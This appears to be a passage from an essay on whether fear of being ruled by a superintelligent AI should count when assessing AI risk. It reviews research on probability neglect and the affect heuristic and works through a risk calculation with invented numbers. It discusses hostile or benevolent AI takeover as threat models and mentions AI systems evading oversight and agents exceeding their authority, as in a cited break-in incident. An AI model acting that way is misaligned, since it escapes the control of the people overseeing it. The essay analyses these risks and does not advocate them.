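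Obedience could be bad for the machine too. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to serve willingly would violate their autonomy, even though they would be happy to obey. A system has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and nobody knows whether this would be true of a superintelligence. If it were, people who avoided being ruled by building a machine that wants only to follow orders would become its masters.

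## How much should these feelings count when the risk is assessed?

Dread of being subordinated is a good reason to investigate a danger, and it can be evidence of how bad the outcome would be, but it is poor evidence of how likely the outcome is. People who confuse these uses can easily count the same feeling twice.

The usual formula for risk multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Feelings can still affect the result, because somebody has to decide which outcomes to include and how bad each one would be. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about what role feelings should play, mostly in assessing the risks of nuclear power, chemicals and terrorism. People can check their fears of those hazards against past experience, which they can't do with superintelligence.

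### Does fear drown out probability?

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people who feel strongly about an outcome concentrate on how bad it would be and pay much too little attention to how likely it is. He doesn't claim that they ignore probability completely.

His clearest example is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

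| Imagined outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If $7 is a sensible price for avoiding a 1% chance of a shock, then avoiding an almost certain shock should be worth nearly $700. But each participant saw only one probability, and it's hard to put a price on a 1% chance without another to compare it to. In another study Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of serious injury by three times as much. Nothing in that study was especially frightening, so part of the problem may be that people are bad at judging small probabilities.

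Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. The tenfold higher risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. This fits his theory, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. The highest answer available was "$800 or more", which probably held down payments most in the gruesome version, where they started higher.

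Other researchers found a much larger effect when they compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas. Even when the risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the nuclear waste and more inclined to do something about it. The outrage it provoked had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

If fear of machine rule works the same way, someone who vividly pictures a hostile ruler may be about as alarmed by a one-in-a-thousand chance as by a one-in-ten chance. Their alarm would then be almost no evidence of which figure is closer to the truth.

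Sunstein makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. People may then reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Superintelligence may be such a case, since experts' estimates of catastrophe range from well under 1% to near certainty. But maximin helps only if at least one option has a tolerable worst outcome. A ban might leave millions to die in a pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped, or might let a dictatorship build one in secret. When every option could end in disaster, people have to go back to asking which disasters are more likely.

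### Feelings as information

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people react to a danger in two ways. They think about its probability and consequences, and they have feelings about it, which depend on things like how easily they can picture it and how soon it might happen. When the two conflict, feelings often determine what people do. In experiments, the hearts of volunteers waiting for an electric shock beat faster if they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

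But people who lack these feelings can make terrible decisions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game with four decks, two of which paid well but occasionally lost so much that anyone who kept using them would lose overall. Players with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, but they went back to the bad decks sooner than other players and often went bankrupt. Other players began to sweat slightly just before choosing a risky card, but these patients did not.

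The experiment doesn't show that fear always helps. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that if the risky decks had paid better overall, the patients would have won more than everyone else. They also think fear has cost many savers money by keeping them out of the stock market.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied which hazards people dread, helped identify the "affect heuristic", in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by whether they feel good or bad about it overall. Dangerous technologies tend to be useful, because nobody would put up with them otherwise, but people often assume that the riskier a technology is, the less useful it must be. In a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, people who were told that a technology such as nuclear power had great benefits judged it to be less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks.

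Someone who finds AI humiliating may overestimate its dangers and underestimate its benefits. A programmer who loves working with AI may do the opposite, and is probably less likely to suspect that feelings are affecting their judgment.

### Mistakes or values?

People who fear nuclear waste more than radon may have estimated both risks correctly. Radon seeps out of the ground by itself, whereas a company or government chooses where to put nuclear waste and can impose it on people who object. Someone can reasonably care about that difference even if the two cause the same number of cancers.

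*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) makes a broader version of this objection to Sunstein, who wants expert officials to weigh costs and benefits with some protection from public pressure. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, studies "cultural cognition", people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. Someone who distrusts big business, for example, may see more danger in a chemical plant than someone who admires big business. If public fears express values, then handing decisions to experts removes those values from the law as well as correcting factual mistakes. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) adds that anyone genuinely committed to democracy can't simply dismiss such fears as irrational.

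In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replies that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited rationality, partly because people pick up fears from those around them. He thinks it explains how people come to fear the wrong things, but does not justify deferring to those fears.

Each side seems right about a different kind of disagreement. If two groups disagree about how often chemical plants explode, at most one of them is correct, and learning that their politics explains the disagreement is a reason to trust both less. If they disagree about whether a town should depend on one powerful company, neither has made a factual mistake. Whether machines will probably seize power is a factual question, and AI researchers may know more about it than most people. But someone who wouldn't want to live under a machine, even a good one, is mainly expressing a value, and knowing how to train a neural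 network doesn't give anyone special authority on that.

Kahan also may offer the best defence of Sunstein in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). He suggests that arguments about costs and benefits help people with conflicting values avoid a fight. Two senators who could never agree about human dignity might still agree on a safety test. This is an advantage for AI policy, since people's confidence in AI depends partly on their politics. The disadvantage is that a calculation limited to deaths and money would count the kind ruler as harmless, even though nobody had argued that governing oneself is worthless.

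The philosopher Sabine Roeser has a higher opinion of emotions than Sunstein or Slovic. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that emotions can help people notice moral features of a risk that are missing from the numbers, such as whether the people exposed to it agreed to it and will share in the benefits. She thinks emotions involve judgement, so that being indignant about a toxic dump in a poor neighbourhood is partly judging that it is unfair. She accepts that emotions can be mistaken, but thinks people can correct them through reflection, sometimes with the help of other emotions such as sympathy.

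Her view explains why a dislike of machine rule deserves attention, but a feeling can't settle the matter by itself. Many white Americans once felt disgust at interracial marriage, though there was nothing wrong with it. Someone needs to identify what the feeling is a reaction to and explain why that matters. Fear of a kind ruler does fairly well on this test, because it may be a reaction to power that nobody can check, which is what Sparrow objects to. Shame at being outranked does worse, because it's hard to show that anyone is entitled to come first.

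### Deciding what to investigate

When researchers assess AI risk, feelings can affect which dangers they investigate, how likely they think an outcome is, and how bad they think it would be. Feelings need the least justification when they only influence what to investigate. Nobody can study every possible danger, and looking into a groundless fear usually does much less harm than banning something harmless.

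Feelings also influence what people consider a risk in the first place. *Emotions and risk regulation*, a law article, argues that the standard idea of risk leaves out the essential role of emotion, including this influence. If many people dread losing their say over important decisions, for example, researchers could study how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them. They might never think to study this if they started with a list of ways AI could cause deaths.

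But a vivid fear can also take attention away from a duller danger. In the summer of 2001, Americans became obsessed with sharks. Sunstein found 940 references to shark attacks in a single month's news, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Similarly, a hostile AI ruler is easier to picture than a government that slowly loses the ability to work without AI, so people who chose all their research topics according to dread would probably neglect the second danger.

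### Judging how likely an outcome is

An experienced firefighter who suddenly feels that a floor is about to collapse should leave the building, even if she can't explain why. She has been in many burning buildings, and the feeling may be a response to heat or sounds that she hasn't consciously noticed. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so nobody's feelings about one have been trained by experience in this way. An engineer who works with AI agents every day may have a useful sense of when they are about to misbehave, but should try to work out what prompts that sense before relying on it to judge much more capable systems.

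Feelings unrelated to a danger can change people's estimates of it. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who had read a sad newspaper story gave higher estimates for risks such as floods and disease than people who had read a happy one. The economist Kip Viscusi found that when industry and government disagreed about a danger, people gave more weight to the more alarming side. Someone who hears Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about extinction may likewise lean towards Hinton because his view is more alarming, before comparing their arguments.

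Concluding from this that a hostile ruler is unlikely would be the genetic fallacy. But people who are horrified by machine rule should try to estimate its probability as they would if the prospect didn't bother them. If that estimate would be lower, they need evidence for the difference.

### Judging how bad it would be

The case for counting feelings is strongest when people judge how bad an outcome would be. If most people would be miserable under a kind ruler, that misery is part of the harm, whether or not philosophers think it is justified.

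People's dread of machine rule now is an uncertain guide to how miserable they would be under it. Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish the emotions people feel now about a future event from the emotions they expect to feel when it happens. A patient may be terrified of an operation even though he correctly expects it to be only unpleasant. Someone may also dread machine rule now and get used to it within a year. Most chess and Go players seem to have got used to machines that outplay them, although those machines have no power over them.

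Subordination could also harm people without making them miserable. If Philip Pettit is right that a happy slave is unfree, the assessment should include a loss of freedom even if everyone adapts to a kind ruler. Anyone who includes both the misery and the loss of freedom should check that they aren't counting the same loss twice.

The distress people feel today is a separate harm. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein says that public fear is itself a harm and causes others, such as the economic damage when frightened people stop flying. He concludes that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits outweigh the costs, though he would normally try giving people information first. If thousands of people are losing sleep over superintelligence, that harm should not be multiplied by the probability that superintelligence will arrive, because it is already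 happening. It matters when comparing policies, but only to the extent that a policy would reduce it.

Sunstein doesn't think every subjective loss should count. People who like to discriminate by race suffer a real loss when the law stops them, but he would give that loss no weight. The wish to outrank machines isn't much like the wish to discriminate, as long as machines have no interests that people could harm. If some future AI systems did have such interests, people who wanted to keep them subordinate just to feel superior would have a weaker case.

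### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an assessor gives the hostile ruler a probability of 0.02 and a harm of 100. She gives the kind ruler a probability of 0.10 and a harm of 0, because she counts only deaths, injuries and lost income. She gives the indifferent superior a probability of 0.20 and a harm of 5, because it might take resources people need. She treats every other future as harmless. These numbers are invented only to show how the calculation works.

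She calculates the expected harm by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm and adding the results. The hostile ruler adds 2, the kind ruler 0 and the indifferent superior 1, for a total of 3.

She could include her feelings about subordination in two ways. She could count subordination as a loss of 10 under each of the kind ruler and the indifferent superior, so their harms become 10 and 15. Or she could leave the harms unchanged and let her dread raise the probability of a hostile ruler from 0.02 to 0.05.

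| Future | Original assessment | Subordination counts as a loss | Dread raises the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ruler | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Kind ruler | 0.10 × 0 = 0 | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 0.10 × 0 = 0 |
| Indifferent superior | 0.20 × 5 = 1 | 0.20 × 15 = 3 | 0.20 × 5 = 1 |
| Expected harm | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The total is 6 either way, but she needs a different kind of argument for each change.

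Counting subordination as a loss is a value judgement. Someone who scores rule by a hostile superintelligence as a loss of 100 and rule by a kind one as a loss of 10 has to explain why people would lose something important under the kind ruler, and why that loss is a tenth as bad. Pettit's theory of freedom could support the explanation, and so could evidence that people would remain unhappy. No discovery about how AI systems behave could show that the right number is 10 rather than 0.

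She also has to be consistent. If she minds unchecked power, she can add nothing for a superior machine that people can correct and switch off. But if she minds being outranked, she should add 10 for that machine too. If its probability were 0.30, the total would rise from 6 to 9. She shouldn't add 10 for the hostile ruler unless her original 100 left out what it is like to live under one.

Raising the probability to 0.05 requires evidence about machines and the people who build them, because a probability is a claim about what will happen. New tests might show that AI systems evade human oversight more often than she had thought, or she might find a mistake in an argument that had reassured her. Either could make 0.05 the better estimate, even for someone who felt no dread. The horror of a hostile ruler isn't a reason to raise the probability, because she has already included it in the harm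 of 100.

The choice also affects what she should do about the risk. Suppose she can support only one of two projects. One would halve the probability of a hostile ruler. The other would keep more machines under human control, which would halve the probabilities of the kind ruler and the indifferent superior. Assume that a harmless future replaces any outcome a project prevents.

| Assessment | Expected harm | Reduction from preventing hostility | Reduction from keeping control |
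|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Subordination counts as a loss | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Dread raises the probability | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 9 | 2.5 | 2 |

If she counts subordination as a loss, she should pay for the project on human control. If her dread instead makes her think a hostile machine is more likely, she should pay for the other project. So a person who minds being ruled by any machine, but expresses this by exaggerating the chance of a cruel one, may spend money on the wrong problem.

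The last row shows how she could count one feeling twice. She hates the thought of machines in charge, so she adds the losses of 10. The same hatred makes a hostile ruler seem more likely, so she raises that probability as well. The expected harm is now three times the original figure, though she has learned nothing new about machines. Both changes would be fine if she had an argument about freedom for the first and new test results for the second.

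A critic who noticed that she was upset could make the opposite mistake. He would be right to reject a probability based only on her dread. But if he also deleted the losses of 10 because they sounded emotional, he would be assuming that subordination doesn't matter, which is also a value judgement.

### Talk of humiliation and enslavement

Campaigners who warn that AI will enslave or humiliate people can be informative if those words describe something specific about the future they expect. "Enslave" could mean that machines would hold power that nobody could check or take back, as in Pettit's example of the kind master. The word draws attention to a loss that someone counting only deaths would miss.

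But most listeners will probably think of chains and forced labour. If the campaigner's argument supports only the prospect of a kind ruler, or of a gradual dependence on obedient machines, the word makes people imagine a hostile ruler instead, and they may come to think one is likely. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from all possible causes, which include terrorism. Apparently, describing one part of a risk vividly can make it seem bigger than the whole risk.

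Some people would feel humiliated if machines surpassed them. A campaigner who uses that feeling as evidence of danger is being misleading, because a machine that makes a mathematician feel small may be no threat to him. Claiming that everyone will feel humiliated is also misleading, because reactions vary a lot even among Go professionals.

An honest warning would describe the future it warns about, give at least a rough probability, and make clear which losses depend on values that listeners may not share. Campaigners could say, "We think there is a small chance that AI will take power and treat people cruelly. There is a larger chance that it will treat them well but never let them overrule it, and we think that would be bad too." This is less exciting than "AI will enslave us", but it lets people identify which part they disagree with.

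Sunstein thinks a democratic government may use vivid images to discourage people from serious risks such as smoking, partly because tobacco companies also appeal to emotions and partly because voters can punish a government that manipulates them. His defence is weaker for warnings about superintelligence, because experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would kill people, whereas research has established that smoking does. People also can't vote out a campaign group or the head of an AI company.

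### Do frightening warnings backfire?

Some old evidence from health campaigns suggests that frightening messages can backfire. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that a very frightening message about dental hygiene made people avoid the subject afterwards. In 1966, Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer. The most frightening film made people less willing to have an X-ray but more likely to cut down on smoking. Whether a message backfires can therefore depend on what the researchers measure.

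Later evidence is more favourable to frightening messages. In a 2015 review of 127 papers, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages generally had a modest effect in the intended direction, especially when they also told people what they could do about the danger. The review found no circumstances in which the messages reliably backfired. But most of the research was about health, where people can usually protect themselves by, for example, getting a test or giving up smoking. Ordinary people can do very little about superintelligence, so a frightening message about it may be more likely to make them stop listening.

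In the experiments with news headlines, warnings of AI catastrophe didn't distract people from AI's immediate harms. No experiment appears to have tested whether talk of humiliation or enslavement backfires, so neither campaigners nor their critics can claim to have shown whether it works.

A warning that persuades people could also have bad side effects. If the Chinese experiments on threatening robots and hierarchy are right, a campaign against machine rule might make some people more willing to accept a human strongman. This is speculative, since those experiments measured reactions to short articles and videos.

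The essay in New Humanist argues that fear could also backfire by leading legislators to rush through laws that weaken judicial review or public debate, and that these laws could outlast the panic. It recommends that AI laws be limited, open to challenge and reversible, and notes that the European Union's AI Act has periodic reviews but no expiry date. However, a law with an expiry date might lapse while people felt calm and be gone when they needed it.

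The essay's main evidence comes from other panics, but its own example from California suggests that public concern doesn't always rush politicians into action. In 2024, the state tried to pass a law to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Four in five Americans supported it, according to the essay, but the bill failed after heavy lobbying by AI companies and others.

Reassurance can backfire too. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more worried after discussing a very unlikely danger, even when most of the discussion was trustworthy reassurance. Talking about the danger seems to make it easier to picture. He suggests changing the subject may work better than repeating that the risk is low. Changing the subject might calm people, but nobody should recommend it for a danger that could turn out to be serious.

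### When calm misleads

A lack of fear is no better than fear as evidence of how large a risk is. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that evolution prepared people to fear snakes, spiders and heights, but not cars, cigarettes or hamburgers, which kill far more people. On this account, evolution did not prepare people to fear a superintelligence in a data centre either. People who have seen frightening films about AI may still fear it, but they are likely to fear whatever it does in the films.

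People also tend to treat very small risks as zero. In one study Sunstein cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. But over 55 years, two trips a day add up to about 40,000 trips and a 1% chance of death. A company that releases a new AI system every few months could make a similar mistake if it assessed the risk of each release separately.

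Fear also tends to arrive late. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and gradually drop it as their memories fade. In a small study described by Loewenstein and colleagues, nine students agreed, for a dollar, to tell a joke in front of their class a week later, and six backed out when the time came. Those students could still back out, but people who became afraid of a superintelligence only once it was in charge might not be able to do anything about it.

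Sunstein's magazine essay *Worst-Case Scenarios* treats both neglect and hysteria as problems. He says people are much more likely to protect themselves when reminded of actual cases in which things went wrong. No such case exists for rule by a superintelligence. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face can remind people that AI agents sometimes exceed their authority, as long as nobody presents these incidents as precursors to a takeover.

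Gradual loss of control may never frighten people, because there might be no particular day when anything alarming happens. People would also feel good about an obedient and helpful machine, and the affect heuristic would then lead them to judge it safer than their evidence supported.

This can happen to AI experts too. If the assessor in the example enjoyed her work on AI so much that she lowered the probability of a hostile ruler from 0.02 to 0.005, the expected harm would fall from 3 to 1.5. She would need evidence for that change, just as she would for raising the probability to 0.05, but her colleagues might be less likely to ask for it.
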